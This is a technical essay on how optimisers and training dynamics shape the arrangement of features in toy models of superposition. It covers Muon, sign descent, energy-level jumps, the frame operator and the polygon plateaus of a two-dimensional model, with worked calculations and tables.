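Everything so far assumes that weights move in proportion to their gradients. Muon, an optimiser that has become popular for training large models, works differently. It splits the update to a whole weight matrix into separate directions, each pairing an input pattern with an output pattern, and rescales them to the same size. The weights then move as fast along a direction with a weak gradient as along one with a strong gradient.

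Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, worked out what this does to a two-layer linear network. They analysed spectral descent, a simplified Muon without momentum, starting from tiny weights and under the same assumptions as the exact solution by Saxe and colleagues. Gradient flow needs a time proportional to 1/s for a component of strength s. Under spectral descent, each layer's share of the component grows at speed 1, so at time t the network has learned

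min(t², s)

All components grow together until each reaches its target. For strengths of 1, 0.7 and 0.49, the weakest component finishes first, at time 0.7, followed by the others at 0.84 and 1. The network doesn't pass near the saddles that slow down gradient flow. In practice, training steps have a finite size. Once a component is nearly learned, the rescaling turns its small remaining error into a full-sized step, so the component oscillates around its target.

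They also trained a small image network with the full Muon optimizer. Each handwritten digit came with one bright pixel whose position indicated the label, so the network could use the digit's shape, the pixel or both. The network relied on the shape alone for much longer with stochastic gradient descent than with Muon, which fits the idea that Muon learns both features at once.

This result doesn't carry over neatly to superposition, because Muon equalises directions in a matrix, and the toy model has more features than directions. In the extreme case of one hidden dimension, W is a single row, so spectral descent can rescale only the length of the whole update. The two-weight model would follow exactly the same path as under gradient flow, past the saddle at (1, 0), and learn the same feature first, but without the long pause near the saddle.

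### What Adam does to the order

Adam, the default optimiser in much of machine learning, scales each weight's update separately. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If both averages cover only the latest step, the result is just the gradient's sign, and every weight moves by the same amount. Theorists call this sign descent and often study it in place of Adam.

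Under gradient flow from the starting point (0.1, −0.0001), the two-weight model half learned its features at times 0.6 and 2.3. Under sign descent, both weights move outwards at speed 1, so they reach the half-learned point at about 0.61 and 0.71. The units of time aren't comparable between the two methods, but the gap between the features has almost gone. The strengths of the features no longer affect the timing either, because they change only the size of the gradient, and sign descent uses only its sign.

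*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) analyses this escape from the origin in diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own chain of weights. Sign descent leaves quickly because its step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, which are small there. In a classification example in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), gradient flow produced a network that used only one of two useful input directions, while sign descent learned both. Dragutinović and colleagues say that the exact calculation is hard for Adam itself, and note only that sign descent on a diagonal linear network behaves exactly like spectral descent.

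But sign descent doesn't always learn things together. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 weights on two tasks, each of which required moving the weights along its own random direction. With stochastic gradient descent, the time to learn the second, rarer task was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. With sign descent, learning of the second task sped up only after the first was finished, and it took about twice as long as the first, however rare it was. Adam's results were between those of the other two methods.

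This happened because every weight affected both tasks. The more common task had the larger gradient, so it determined the sign of the update for almost every weight until that task was nearly learned. Liu and colleagues isolated this effect using a loss with four squared terms, each a tenth as important as the one before. Sign descent reduced all four terms at the same pace when each depended on its own weight, but one after another when the problem was rotated so that every term depended on every weight. Gradient descent gave the same curves in both cases.

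*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End* (2025) finds a similar contrast in a one-layer linear memory with common and rare classes. Muon learned the classes evenly regardless of which vectors represented them, while how evenly Adam learned them depended strongly on those vectors.

The toy model starts out close to the unrotated case, since every weight in W belongs to the column of a single feature. While the columns are small, the main part of each weight's gradient is the weight itself times the feature's strength. A short calculation then suggests what Adam should do:

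- If features differ only in importance, the running averages scale together and the difference cancels, so the columns should grow at about the same speed.
- If a feature's column gets a sizeable gradient in only a fraction q of batches, the average gradient shrinks by q and the root of the average square by √q. The column then grows at a speed proportional to √q. A feature that appears in a hundredth as many batches grows about a tenth as fast, not a hundredth.

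Features in the standard toy model differ only in importance, so Adam should remove most of the early learning order that gradient flow predicts. Importance would matter again once the columns are large enough to interfere with each other, because it then helps determine the sign of the combined gradient.

Unlike gradient descent, sign descent also favours particular directions. It makes every entry of a small column grow at the same speed, so in two dimensions the columns turn towards the four diagonals. With five features, at least two would turn towards the same diagonal and have to separate later. Overlaps like these can reverse progress. When Liu and colleagues used sign descent on up to 100 tasks with only 10 weights, some skills improved and then got worse.

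Sign descent, which ignores the gradient's size, is not always faster than gradient descent. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) compares the two methods on predicting the next word with a linear model, where the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k^α. At α = 1, which is close to real text, the number of steps needed to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size for gradient descent, but only with its square root for sign descent. When α is above 1, gradient descent scales better. The student experiments with a between 1.1 and 2.0 are in this range, and Chen, Chen and colleagues trained them with stochastic gradient descent.

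No published study appears to compare optimisers on the toy model itself, although Adam is common in work on superposition. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses it for every model, and *Toy Model of Superposition*, an interactive version of the model by Elhage and colleagues, uses AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. So an Adam-trained model that learns its features together isn't good evidence against the gradient-flow account.

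A direct test would be to train the same initial weights with gradient descent and with Adam, on features of unequal importance, and record when each column reaches half its final squared length. This would take little compute. Both runs would need the same fixed batch size, since gradient noise can also affect the final arrangement.

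## Jumps between geometric arrangements

Once columns are large enough to interfere with each other, the groups of features that share dimensions can still change. In the toy model, these changes are sometimes sudden. Elhage and colleagues left two observations about training for others to investigate. Both involve such sudden changes, and both depend on how much of a dimension each feature gets.

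### How much of a dimension a feature has

Elhage and colleagues measure room with feature dimensionality, the quantity that misled Bal's control runs:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator includes feature i itself, which contributes ‖Wᵢ‖⁴. A feature therefore has D = 1 if its column overlaps with no other column, and every overlap lowers D. If a column is much smaller than the ones it overlaps, its D is close to 0.

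Here are the values for three regular arrangements with columns of length 1:

| Arrangement | Denominator for each feature | D | Sum over all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digon (two opposite features) | 1 + 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 | 2/5 | 2 |

In each case, the values add up to the number of dimensions that the arrangement occupies. If a third feature of length ½ joins the axis of a digon, the denominator for each original feature grows from 2 to 2¼, so its D falls from 1/2 to 4/9. The third feature has D = (1/16)/(9/16) = 1/9. The three values still add up to 1, so the third feature's D equals the total that the other two lost. The values for features on a single axis always add up to 1, because each feature's D is its share of the total squared length.

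Because D uses squared overlaps, it ignores their sign. Two features that point in exactly the same direction, which the model can't distinguish, each score 1/2, just like the members of a digon. D = 1/2 is therefore a sign that features share a dimension, but not necessarily that the model can distinguish them.

Elhage and colleagues plotted D for every feature in models with many equally important features, trained at different sparsities. The values clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, and 3/8 for a square antiprism (eight points in three dimensions, like a cube with its top face twisted). Larger shapes were often combinations of smaller ones in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and a perpendicular digon, so three features have D = 2/3 and two have D = 1/2, instead of all five having D = 3/5.

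### Features that swap places

Elhage and colleagues then took one model in which every feature ended up in a digon and plotted each feature's D during training. Some features jumped from one value of D to another and swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at each jump, very slightly at the first and more at the second. The paper calls these "energy level" jumps.

The plot doesn't show how the columns moved, but a model with four features and two dimensions is small enough to follow by hand. This example uses the high-sparsity limit with equal importance, biases held at zero, and the same units as the two-weight model. Features 1 and 2 form a digon on the horizontal axis, and feature 3 is alone on the vertical axis, pointing up. Feature 4 is the new half-length feature from the calculation above, on the same side as feature 1.

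Features 1 and 4 overlap positively, so gradient flow shrinks both until their squared lengths add up to 1. They end at 0.8 and 0.2. All gradients are now zero and the loss is 1. This is a saddle, because feature 4 could still leave its axis and point downwards, opposite feature 3, where it would interfere with nothing. A small push in that direction (a vertical component of −0.01) is enough to start the escape. Solving the gradient flow numerically gives:

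| Time | Loss | D₁ | D₂ | D₃ | D₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 2.00 |
| 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 1.98 |
| 1.36 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.96 |
| 1.66 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.99 |
| End | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

This is the kind of jump that Elhage and colleagues describe. Feature 4 leaves a crowded axis and two digons form. Most of the drop in loss happens within about 0.6 units of time, after a longer period of little change.

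The example also shows how D can mislead. Feature 3's value falls from 1 to 1/2, which looks like a jump, but its column never moves. The value falls only because another feature now shares its dimension. Features 1 and 4 could also swap values of D before feature 4 escapes without changing the loss, because the loss is the same however a total squared length of 1 is split between them.

### Is a smooth loss curve made of small jumps?

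Elhage and colleagues suspected from these jumps that the smooth loss curves of larger models are many small jumps of this kind added together. They support this with the single run described above, which had two jumps, and a comparison with sudden changes that other researchers had found in language models and in networks trained on modular arithmetic. Those cases show that networks can change suddenly, but not that a smooth curve is made of such changes.

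The idea is plausible because each jump would be small in a large model. In the four-feature example, the loss is 4 when all the weights are zero, and the jump lowers it by 1. In a model with 1,000 features, the same jump would remove a thousandth of the starting loss, which would be hard to see in a noisy curve. If jumps also came less than 0.6 units of time apart on average, they would overlap and the loss would fall smoothly.

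But the smoothness may have a simpler explanation. As the one-feature equation showed, features with slightly different strengths that grow one after another also produce a smooth curve, without any feature moving from one arrangement to another. The loss curve alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Better evidence would require recording the weights throughout training, for many random seeds and several model sizes. Researchers could then identify jumps by looking for columns that change direction, rather than by using D, which also changes for features that don't move. They could compare the share of the total fall in loss that happens during jumps with the share in randomly chosen stretches of the same length. If the suspicion is right, larger models should have more jumps with smaller drops, and the jumps together should still account for most of the fall. The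 suspicion is wrong if most of the fall happens while columns grow longer without changing direction.

The best match between drops in the loss and geometric arrangements comes from the two-dimensional model. Its possible arrangements are few enough to list, so Chen and colleagues could link plateaus in the loss to particular polygons. This is useful evidence that jumps are real, but results from a model with a handful of features can't establish what happens when thousands of jumps overlap in time.

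Another experiment gives reason to doubt that training makes every available jump. Elhage and colleagues trained models to represent five features in two dimensions, each active in 5 per cent of inputs, and then varied how often one of them appeared. As it became rarer, the pentagon first bent to give that feature less room. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement became two digons, with the rare feature dropped. The calculated loss curves for the two arrangements cross at that point.

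This is a jump between separately trained models, caused by a change in the data. It shows which arrangement is best, but not whether training reaches it. Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent has trouble moving between solutions with different geometries, and that many of their runs ended in the worse one. They had to train each model several times and keep the best result. So a run can stop when a better arrangement exists but no downhill path leads to it. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't show that the model has found the best arrangement.

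### From two clusters to an octahedron

The other observation comes from a model with six features and three dimensions, which is small enough to draw. The features form two sets of three. Features in the same set are always on or off together, but each takes its own random value between 0 and 1 when on. The two sets switch on independently.

Elhage and colleagues found that training on this data went through distinct stages, each visible in the loss curve and corresponding to a simple geometric change in the six columns. The model began with a linear solution based on principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the data varies most. It ended with an octahedron, in which the six features form three digons at right angles to one another, each pairing a feature from one set with one from the other.

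The variance of the data can explain why the linear solution comes first. Let p be the probability that a set is on. Because the features in a set come on together, the data varies most along the direction that raises all three at once, with a variance of p/12 + 3p(1 − p)/4. The differences between features in the same set have a variance of only p/12 in each direction. For p = 0.05, the variance along the shared direction is almost ten times as large. By the one-feature equation, the model should therefore learn the two shared directions, one for each set, in about a tenth of the time needed for a difference.

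At that point the three columns of a set coincide. Whenever the set is on, the model outputs the average of the set's three values for each feature. It has learned which set is present and roughly how large the values are, but it can't yet distinguish the set's three features.

The average loss for each arrangement follows from the same recipe for the data, counting squared errors over all six features:

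| Arrangement | Average loss | For p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned, constant outputs at their best values | 2p − 1.5p² | 0.096 |
| One shared direction for each set | p/3 | 0.017 |
| Best linear solution with three dimensions | p/4 | 0.013 |
| Octahedron | p² | 0.0025 |

The loss has fallen by more than four fifths by the time the model has two shared directions. A linear model could use its third dimension for only one of the four remaining differences, and its loss could not then fall below p/4. The octahedron's loss is a fifth of that when p = 0.05, and its advantage grows as the sets get rarer.

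The octahedron works so well because it puts features from the same set at right angles and makes each feature share its axis with one from the other set. Features in the same set are on together, so any overlap between them would cause errors nearly every time the set appeared, but at right angles they don't interfere. The ReLU removes the interference between features that share an axis unless both sets are on, which happens in only a fraction p² of inputs. When Elhage and colleagues trained models on correlated features more generally, the models also tended to put features from the same set at right angles.

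The two clusters' shared directions are perpendicular in the linear solution, but their average directions are exactly opposite in the octahedron. To get from the linear solution to the octahedron, the clusters therefore have to rotate away from each other as well as spread out, and each column has to grow from a length of about 0.58 to 1.

Elhage and colleagues say that the octahedron seems to be a strong attractor, but that the third stage of training varied between runs. Sometimes the features went directly into an antiprism, with two triangles facing each other and one twisted, and sometimes they formed opposite pairs. An octahedron is a regular triangular antiprism, so both routes can lead to the same arrangement. Elhage and colleagues presume that the route depends on which arrangement the columns are closest to when the second stage ends, but they don't report an experiment that tests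 this, or how often each route occurred.

### What older theories explain about the stages

Elhage and colleagues connect these stages to two existing results about simple networks. One is a theorem that two-layer networks tend to learn a linear approximation of their task early in training. The toy model's data doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, but Elhage and colleagues think the same mechanism is probably at work. This fits the long early period described above, when the ReLU model behaves like the linear one. Chen and colleagues note that without the ReLU, computing principal components solves the model's task.

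The other result comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, who in 2019 studied networks that learn about items grouped into categories and subcategories. If the items are animals and plants, and the animals include birds and fish, the network first gives all the animals nearly the same internal vector and all the plants another. Later, the animal vector splits into one for birds and one for fish. Saxe and colleagues saw this splitting in both nonlinear and deep linear networks, and explained it by treating learning as a dynamical system.

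The two sets of three features are a small hierarchy of the same sort. As with single features, the model learns stronger directions first. It therefore learns what the features in a set have in common, which forms a strong direction, before it learns what distinguishes them, which forms weak directions.

Neither result predicts the octahedron, though. The theorem covers the start of training, before the ReLU matters. The analysis of hierarchies describes which vectors branch off from which, but not the angles between the branches. Elhage and colleagues think this analysis could be extended to their case. An extension would have to handle the ReLU, because the final pairing of features from different sets lowers the loss only if negative interference adds nothing to it.

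### The frame operator

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, try to describe all of these arrangements, and the movement between them, with a single object. They call it the frame operator:

F = WWᵀ

F is an m-by-m matrix that records how much squared column length lies along each direction of the hidden space. Like any symmetric matrix, it has eigenvectors, which are directions it stretches without turning. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue, the amount of stretching, and directions with the same eigenvalue form an eigenspace. Renumbering the features reorders the rows and columns of WᵀW but doesn't change F.

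One example has five features of length 1 in three dimensions. Three of them form a triangle in a plane, and two form a digon on the axis perpendicular to it. F has the eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane and 2 on the axis. The inverses, 2/3 and 1/2, are the values of D for a triangle and a digon.

That match is no accident. The denominator in the formula for D is Wᵢ·FWᵢ, so D can also be written as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / λ̄ᵢ

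where λ̄ᵢ is the average eigenvalue that feature i "sees", weighted by how much of its squared length lies in each eigenspace. A high eigenvalue means a crowded direction, and a feature in a crowded direction gets a small fraction of a dimension.

From here, Ivanov and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total. For any feature, dividing by the average eigenvalue gives at most the average of the inverse eigenvalues, so

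Dᵢ ≤ ‖Wᵢ‖² × (average of 1/λ for feature i)

Adding up the right-hand side over all features gives the rank of W, the number of dimensions its columns span. The sum of all the Dᵢ therefore can't exceed that rank, and it equals the rank only if no feature spreads over eigenspaces with different eigenvalues.

This gives their main theorem, which assumes that the model uses its full capacity, meaning that the Dᵢ add up to exactly m. Under this assumption, every feature lies in a single eigenspace, and features in different eigenspaces are perpendicular. Within each eigenspace, the features form a tight frame, a set of vectors whose total squared length is spread evenly over all directions in the space. Digons, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms are all tight frames. If p features of equal length form a tight frame in d dimensions, each has D = d/p, which reproduces the fractions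 that Elhage and colleagues found.

### How strong the assumption is

The theorem assumes full capacity but does not show that training reaches it. Ivanov and colleagues support the assumption with 3,200 training runs on 1,024 equally important features, using 32 hidden widths between 16 and 512, 50 sparsities between 0 and 0.99, and two seeds for each combination. The sum of the Dᵢ was close to m throughout, and slightly below it at high sparsity.

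This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random columns can come close to full capacity too. With n random columns of similar length in m dimensions, a quick estimate puts the sum at about n/(n + m − 1) of the maximum. For 1,024 features, this gives:

| Hidden dimensions | Share of full capacity with random columns |
|---|---|
| 16 | 99% |
| 128 | 89% |
| 256 | 80% |
| 512 | 67% |

We can learn almost nothing about training from a sum close to m in the narrowest models, because a large random set of vectors is already nearly a tight frame. The result is informative mainly for the wider models, and for dense data, where the model represents far fewer than 1,024 features.

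The theorem also requires exact equality, and the runs only come close. Ivanov and colleagues give a second bound for this case. If the sum falls short of the maximum by a fraction ε, the features whose own D is at least a fraction τ below its limit can hold at most ε/τ of the total capacity. For example, with a shortfall of 1 per cent, features at least 10 per cent below their limits can hold up to a tenth of the capacity. They also found that features spread over more eigenspaces as the data got sparser, so the theorem's description is least accurate at high sparsity, where models rely most on superposition.

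An arrangement can satisfy the equality exactly and still be poor. In the four-feature example, the sum of the Dᵢ is exactly 2, which is full capacity, both at the saddle, where the model is stuck at a loss of 1, and at the end, where the loss is 0. Every feature lies in a single eigenspace in both cases. Halfway through the drop, the sum is 1.96, still within about 2 per cent of full capacity.

### How gradient flow moves features between eigenspaces

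The part of the paper about training is in an appendix. Write M for WᵀW. In the toy model, gradient flow changes M according to

dM/dt = −(MΦ + ΦM)

Each entry of the matrix Φ is the product of one output's current error and one input value, averaged over the data, with the error counted as zero when that output's ReLU is off. The diagonal entries show how much the model would gain from representing each feature more strongly, and the other entries show interference between pairs of features.

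Ivanov and colleagues then split the motion into two parts. The eigenvalues of M, which are the same as those of F apart from zeros, rise or fall:

dλₑ/dt = −2λₑ × (average of Φ over eigenspace e)

For a single feature, this is the one-feature equation again. At the same time, features move from one eigenspace to another. Write qᵢₑ for the part of eigenspace e that belongs to feature i, counted in dimensions. It changes at the rate

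dqᵢₑ/dt = Σ 2(λₑ + λ_f)/(λ_f − λₑ) × (EₑΦE_f)ᵢᵢ

The sum runs over all the other eigenspaces f, and Eₑ and E_f are the projections onto eigenspaces e and f. (The paper prints the denominator as λₑ − λ_f, which conflicts with the λ_f − λₑ in its own proof of how the projections change. The version here is the one that follows from the equation for M.) The values of qᵢₑ for all features always sum to the dimension of the eigenspace, so an increase for one feature means an equal total decrease across the others. The third feature joining the digon's axis was a special case of this.

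At the saddle in the four-feature jump, F has eigenvalue 2 on the horizontal axis, where features 1, 2 and 4 lie, and eigenvalue 1 on the vertical axis, where feature 3 is alone. Feature 4 then moves from the horizontal eigenspace to the vertical one. At the end of the jump, each axis has a digon and an eigenvalue of 2.

Ivanov and colleagues prove that movement between eigenspaces stops when Φ and the projections commute, meaning that they can be applied in either order. They show that this holds for suitably symmetric tight frames when all features are equally sparse, but not that the movement always ends in a tight frame. Even where this movement stops, the eigenvalues can still change, so the weights may still be moving. More importantly, a point where movement stops may repel nearby solutions rather than attract them. The saddle in the four-feature example is a point of rest, but a push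 of 0.01 was enough to move the solution away from it.

The paper hypothesizes that tight frames are stable during training, but doesn't prove that gradient flow converges to them from ordinary initial weights. It also cautions that explicitly solving similar systems from mathematical physics is still an open problem. The appendix includes plots labelled as jumps for models with 96 to 256 hidden dimensions, but doesn't analyze how those jumps correspond to changes in the loss.

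The frame operator also lacks some of the information that determines a jump. Flipping the sign of a column of W leaves F unchanged, since the two minus signs cancel in WWᵀ. But flipping one feature in a digon makes both features point in the same direction, which is one of the worst arrangements for the loss. M, which Ivanov and colleagues use to identify particular shapes, preserves the signs, and the signs affect the motion through Φ.

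The limitation matters most for the run that started this line of research. When all features end in digons of full length, F has the eigenvalue 2 in every direction, so the entire hidden space is one eigenspace that contains every feature, whichever partner it has. The equations can still describe how crowding evens out across the dimensions, but the eigenspaces of F no longer show which features have paired up. In Elhage and colleagues' plot, the features were changing places as they approached this state.

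## The polygon plateaus of the two-dimensional model

A plateau in the loss is easier to interpret when we know where training could stop. The best-understood case is the toy model with two hidden dimensions in the high-sparsity limit, where every input has exactly one active feature. Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for its loss and used it to find critical points, most of them regular polygons or squares with something missing. When they trained the model, its plateaus matched these critical points.

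### The loss in closed form

Write c for the number of features, and suppose that feature j is active with value x. Output i is then ReLU(gx + bᵢ), where g is the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ. The correct output is x if i and j are the same feature, and zero otherwise. The error depends only on x, g and the bias, so it can be averaged exactly over all values of x from 0 to 1. Adding up every pair of active feature and output gives

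L = H / (3c)

Dividing by c averages over which feature is active. If the model always outputs zero for some feature, its squared error on that feature is x², which averages 1/3, and the factor of 3 scales this average to 1.

H has two kinds of terms. One is the error a feature makes at its own output. With s for the squared length of its column and b for its bias, and with b zero or negative, this is

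(1 − s)² − 3(1 − s)b + 3b² + b³/s² + b³/s

The first three terms are the error the model would make without the ReLU. The last two correct for small values of x, where the ReLU outputs zero instead of a negative number. The formula applies when s is larger than −b. Otherwise the output is zero for every x, and the term is 1.

The other kind of term is interference. If feature j's column has a dot product g with feature i's column, it adds this to the error at output i:

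(g + b)³/g if g is larger than −b, and 0 otherwise

For example, an overlap of 0.3 produces an error of 0.09 when the bias is zero, but only 0.027 when the bias is −0.1. The negative bias also distorts the feature's own output, raising that error from 0 to 0.028 for a column of length 1. The negative bias still lowers the total error, from 0.09 to 0.055.

When the bias is positive, the ReLU rarely matters. The feature's own error is (1 − s)² − 3(1 − s)b + 3b², and each other feature adds g² + 3gb + 3b². (If g is below −b, the ReLU cuts off part of the output, and that feature adds b³/|g| instead.) A positive bias is the best choice for a feature that the model doesn't represent, even though it makes the model output something when it should output nothing. Positive biases also control which features can enter the arrangement later.

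### Polygons as critical points

Chen and colleagues prove that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of this loss. In a k-gon, k columns of equal length point to the corners of the polygon and share the same bias, while the columns of all other features are zero. Only one combination of length and bias works for each k they use:

| Corners | Column length | Bias | H for these features | Extra cost of the last corner |
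|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 5 | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| 6 | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.867 | 0.630 |
| 7 | 1.448 | −0.967 | 1.749 | 0.881 |
| 8 | 1.550 | −1.291 | 2.773 | 1.024 |

The square reconstructs its four features perfectly, but adding a fifth column creates positive overlaps. In the pentagon, neighbouring columns have a dot product of 0.42, and the bias removes two thirds of it. The columns are longer than 1 to make up for the negative bias. A fully active feature produces an output of 1.09, slightly too high, while a feature value below 0.21 produces zero. In the hexagon, the cut-off is 0.35, so the model outputs zero for roughly the lowest third of each feature's range.

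The last column of the table shows when adding a corner lowers the loss. Leaving a feature out adds at most 1 to H, so including it helps only if the polygon's own error rises by less than that. This is clearly true of the fifth and sixth features, but not of the eighth. With eight features, a heptagon that leaves one out has H = 2.749, slightly lower than the octagon's 2.773, so the octagon is a critical point but not the best arrangement.

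For larger numbers of features, there may be no polygon that includes them all. Chen and colleagues checked every number from 9 to 203 that isn't a multiple of four and found no such polygon. They conjecture that such polygons exist for multiples of four.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

An unrepresented feature has a column of zeros, so its output is constant. If its bias is negative, the ReLU makes that output zero regardless of the bias's exact value, and the feature adds 1 to H.

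If the bias is positive, the model guesses the same value b every time. The feature's own error becomes 1 − 3b + 3b², and the guess also causes an error of 3b² whenever one of the other c − 1 features is active. The total is

1 − 3b + 3cb²

The loss is lowest at b = 1/(2c), the feature's average value, because the feature is active in one input out of c and averages ½ when active. The minimum loss is 1 − 3/(4c), or 0.875 with six features. This value of b is the constant guess from the account of early training.

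Chen and colleagues add a plus to the polygon's name for each unrepresented feature with a positive bias. A 4⁺-gon is a square with one such feature, and a 5⁺-gon is a pentagon with one. Unrepresented features with a negative bias get no mark.

Each minus sign marks a dead corner of a square, meaning one whose bias is very negative. The corner may still have a column, but its output is zero for every input, so the model doesn't represent that feature. A 4⁻-gon therefore represents only three features, and a 4⁻⁻-gon only two. The researchers found dead corners only in squares.

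### The levels for six features

With six features, this notation gives 18 families. Fifteen are squares, with zero to four dead corners and zero to two positive biases. The other three are the pentagon, the 5⁺-gon and the hexagon.

The losses of the squares need almost no calculation. Each live corner costs nothing, each dead corner costs 1, and the two features outside the square cost 1 or 0.875 each. For the plain square, H = 2, so the loss is 2/18 = 0.1111. For the 4⁺-gon, H = 1.875 and the loss is 0.1042. Here are all fifteen:

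| Dead corners | No positive bias | One positive bias | Two positive biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1111 | 0.1042 | 0.0972 |
| 1 | 0.1667 | 0.1597 | 0.1528 |
| 2 | 0.2222 | 0.2153 | 0.2083 |
| 3 | 0.2778 | 0.2708 | 0.2639 |
| 4 | 0.3333 | 0.3264 | 0.3194 |

The pentagon's five corners contribute 0.237 to H and the feature left out contributes 1, giving a loss of 0.0687. The 5⁺-gon, which has a positive bias on that feature, has a loss of 0.0618. The hexagon has the lowest loss on the list, at 0.0482.

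Each family contains many settings of the weights. Rotating all the columns or renumbering the features never changes the loss in this model. Some parameters can also vary because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the pentagon, the sixth feature can have any negative bias, and its column can be nonzero if the bias is negative enough to keep its output at zero.

Chen and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete, and the formula makes it easy to find a critical point that isn't on it. If all six columns are zero and all six biases are 1/12, the gradient is zero and the loss is 0.2917. Training from very small weights plateaus first at this saddle. The saddle is missing from the list because the list is built around squares and larger polygons, with at most two positive biases.

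### What training does

Chen and colleagues ran two sets of experiments with six features. In one, they used the training settings given in the first section, with another 5,000 inputs for testing. They started each run at a square and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights. Starting there makes training visit high-loss critical points early, so transitions are easier to see.

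They used 30 random seeds and plotted every run in which the model moved from one critical point to another. There were seven, besides the example in the main text:

| Runs | Transitions | Loss levels |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 | 0.1528 → 0.1042 → 0.0687 |
| Three runs | 4⁺ → 5 | 0.1042 → 0.0687 |
| One run | 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.2083 → 0.1597 → 0.1111 |
| One run | 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.1597 → 0.1111 |
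| One run | 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.2639 → 0.2153 → 0.1667 |
| One run | 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.2708 → 0.2222 |

For each of these runs, they plotted the loss and, at every plateau, the columns and biases. The arrangements themselves therefore match, which is much stronger evidence than a match between loss values alone.

The other set of experiments had 400 runs of 5,000 passes each. Each run started from weights that a Bayesian learner would still consider plausible after seeing only 100 inputs, drawn at random from the Bayesian posterior. These starting points were more varied, but the runs again settled on plateaus at the losses of known critical points. With 18 such loss levels, some plateaus would match one by chance. If we count any plateau within 0.002 of a level as a match, the levels cover about a quarter of the range between the lowest and the highest, so chance can't plausibly explain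 matches in most of the 400 runs.

Neither set began from small random weights, which is how ordinary training begins. The experiments therefore show that the polygons act as stopping points once the model is near them, but they provide less evidence about how a model reaches its first polygon.

The list of observed transitions also includes 5 → 5⁺, though none of the eight runs plotted individually has that label. The researchers never saw the pentagon turn into a hexagon, even though the hexagon has a lower loss.

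Counting positive biases and represented features explains most of these endings. In every run in the table, each transition uses up one positive bias and adds one represented feature. For example, the run 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4 begins with two represented features and two positive biases, and ends with four represented features. The run that starts at 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ has one of each, so it ends with two represented features. The other four features stay unrepresented, and the loss stays at 0.2222, more than four times that of the hexagon.

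### Why features with negative biases stay out

When a feature is left out and its bias is negative, its output is zero on every input, so the bias gets no gradient, as the first section noted. The feature's zero column gets no gradient either. Both gradients are zero on each training example, and therefore in every batch, so the noise from sampling different batches can't help the model learn the feature.

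The same applies to a dead corner. Its column may still be long, and other outputs may respond to it, but its own output provides no gradient that would raise its bias again.

This makes the 5 → 5⁺ transition hard to explain. The sixth feature's bias would have to rise from below zero to 1/12, but it gets no gradient at an ordinary pentagon. If the transition took place as listed, the feature's output was probably not completely off at the plateau. The squared length of its column would then have to exceed the size of its negative bias, so that the largest values of the feature still produced an output.

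A positive bias keeps the feature's output on, so the feature receives a gradient from every input. Whether its column grows depends on how much room the other columns leave.

### Filling an empty corner

Most of the transitions fill a corner of the square. Before 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺, the model represents three features. During the transition, one of the two features with positive biases fills the fourth corner. Its contribution to H falls from 0.875 to 0, which lowers the loss by 0.0486. Every transition between squares in the table lowers the loss by this amount.

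The formula shows what draws the feature into the corner. Let W be its column, which starts near zero, and let b be its positive bias. Interference at its output includes the term 3gb for each other feature. Added together, these terms are

3b W·V

where V is the sum of all the other columns. Gradient descent lowers this term by moving W in the direction opposite to V. In a complete square, the columns cancel and V is zero. If one corner has no column, V has length 1 and points away from the gap, so W moves into the gap.

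A positive bias makes the output too high whenever another feature is active. If W points away from that feature's column, the interference is negative and brings the output closer to zero.

The push is weak. With six features, the gradient is 0.25/18, or about 0.014, so at a learning rate of 0.005 the column moves by less than 0.0001 per training step. The loss therefore stays nearly flat at first, even though this isn't strictly a critical point.

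That last detail conflicts with how the paper defines these families. Chen and colleagues allow a dead corner's column to have any length whose square is smaller than the size of its negative bias. But if some other feature has a positive bias, the gradient is zero only when all the columns add to zero. For a square with one dead corner, this requires the dead column to have length 1. The other allowed lengths give the same loss but a nonzero gradient.

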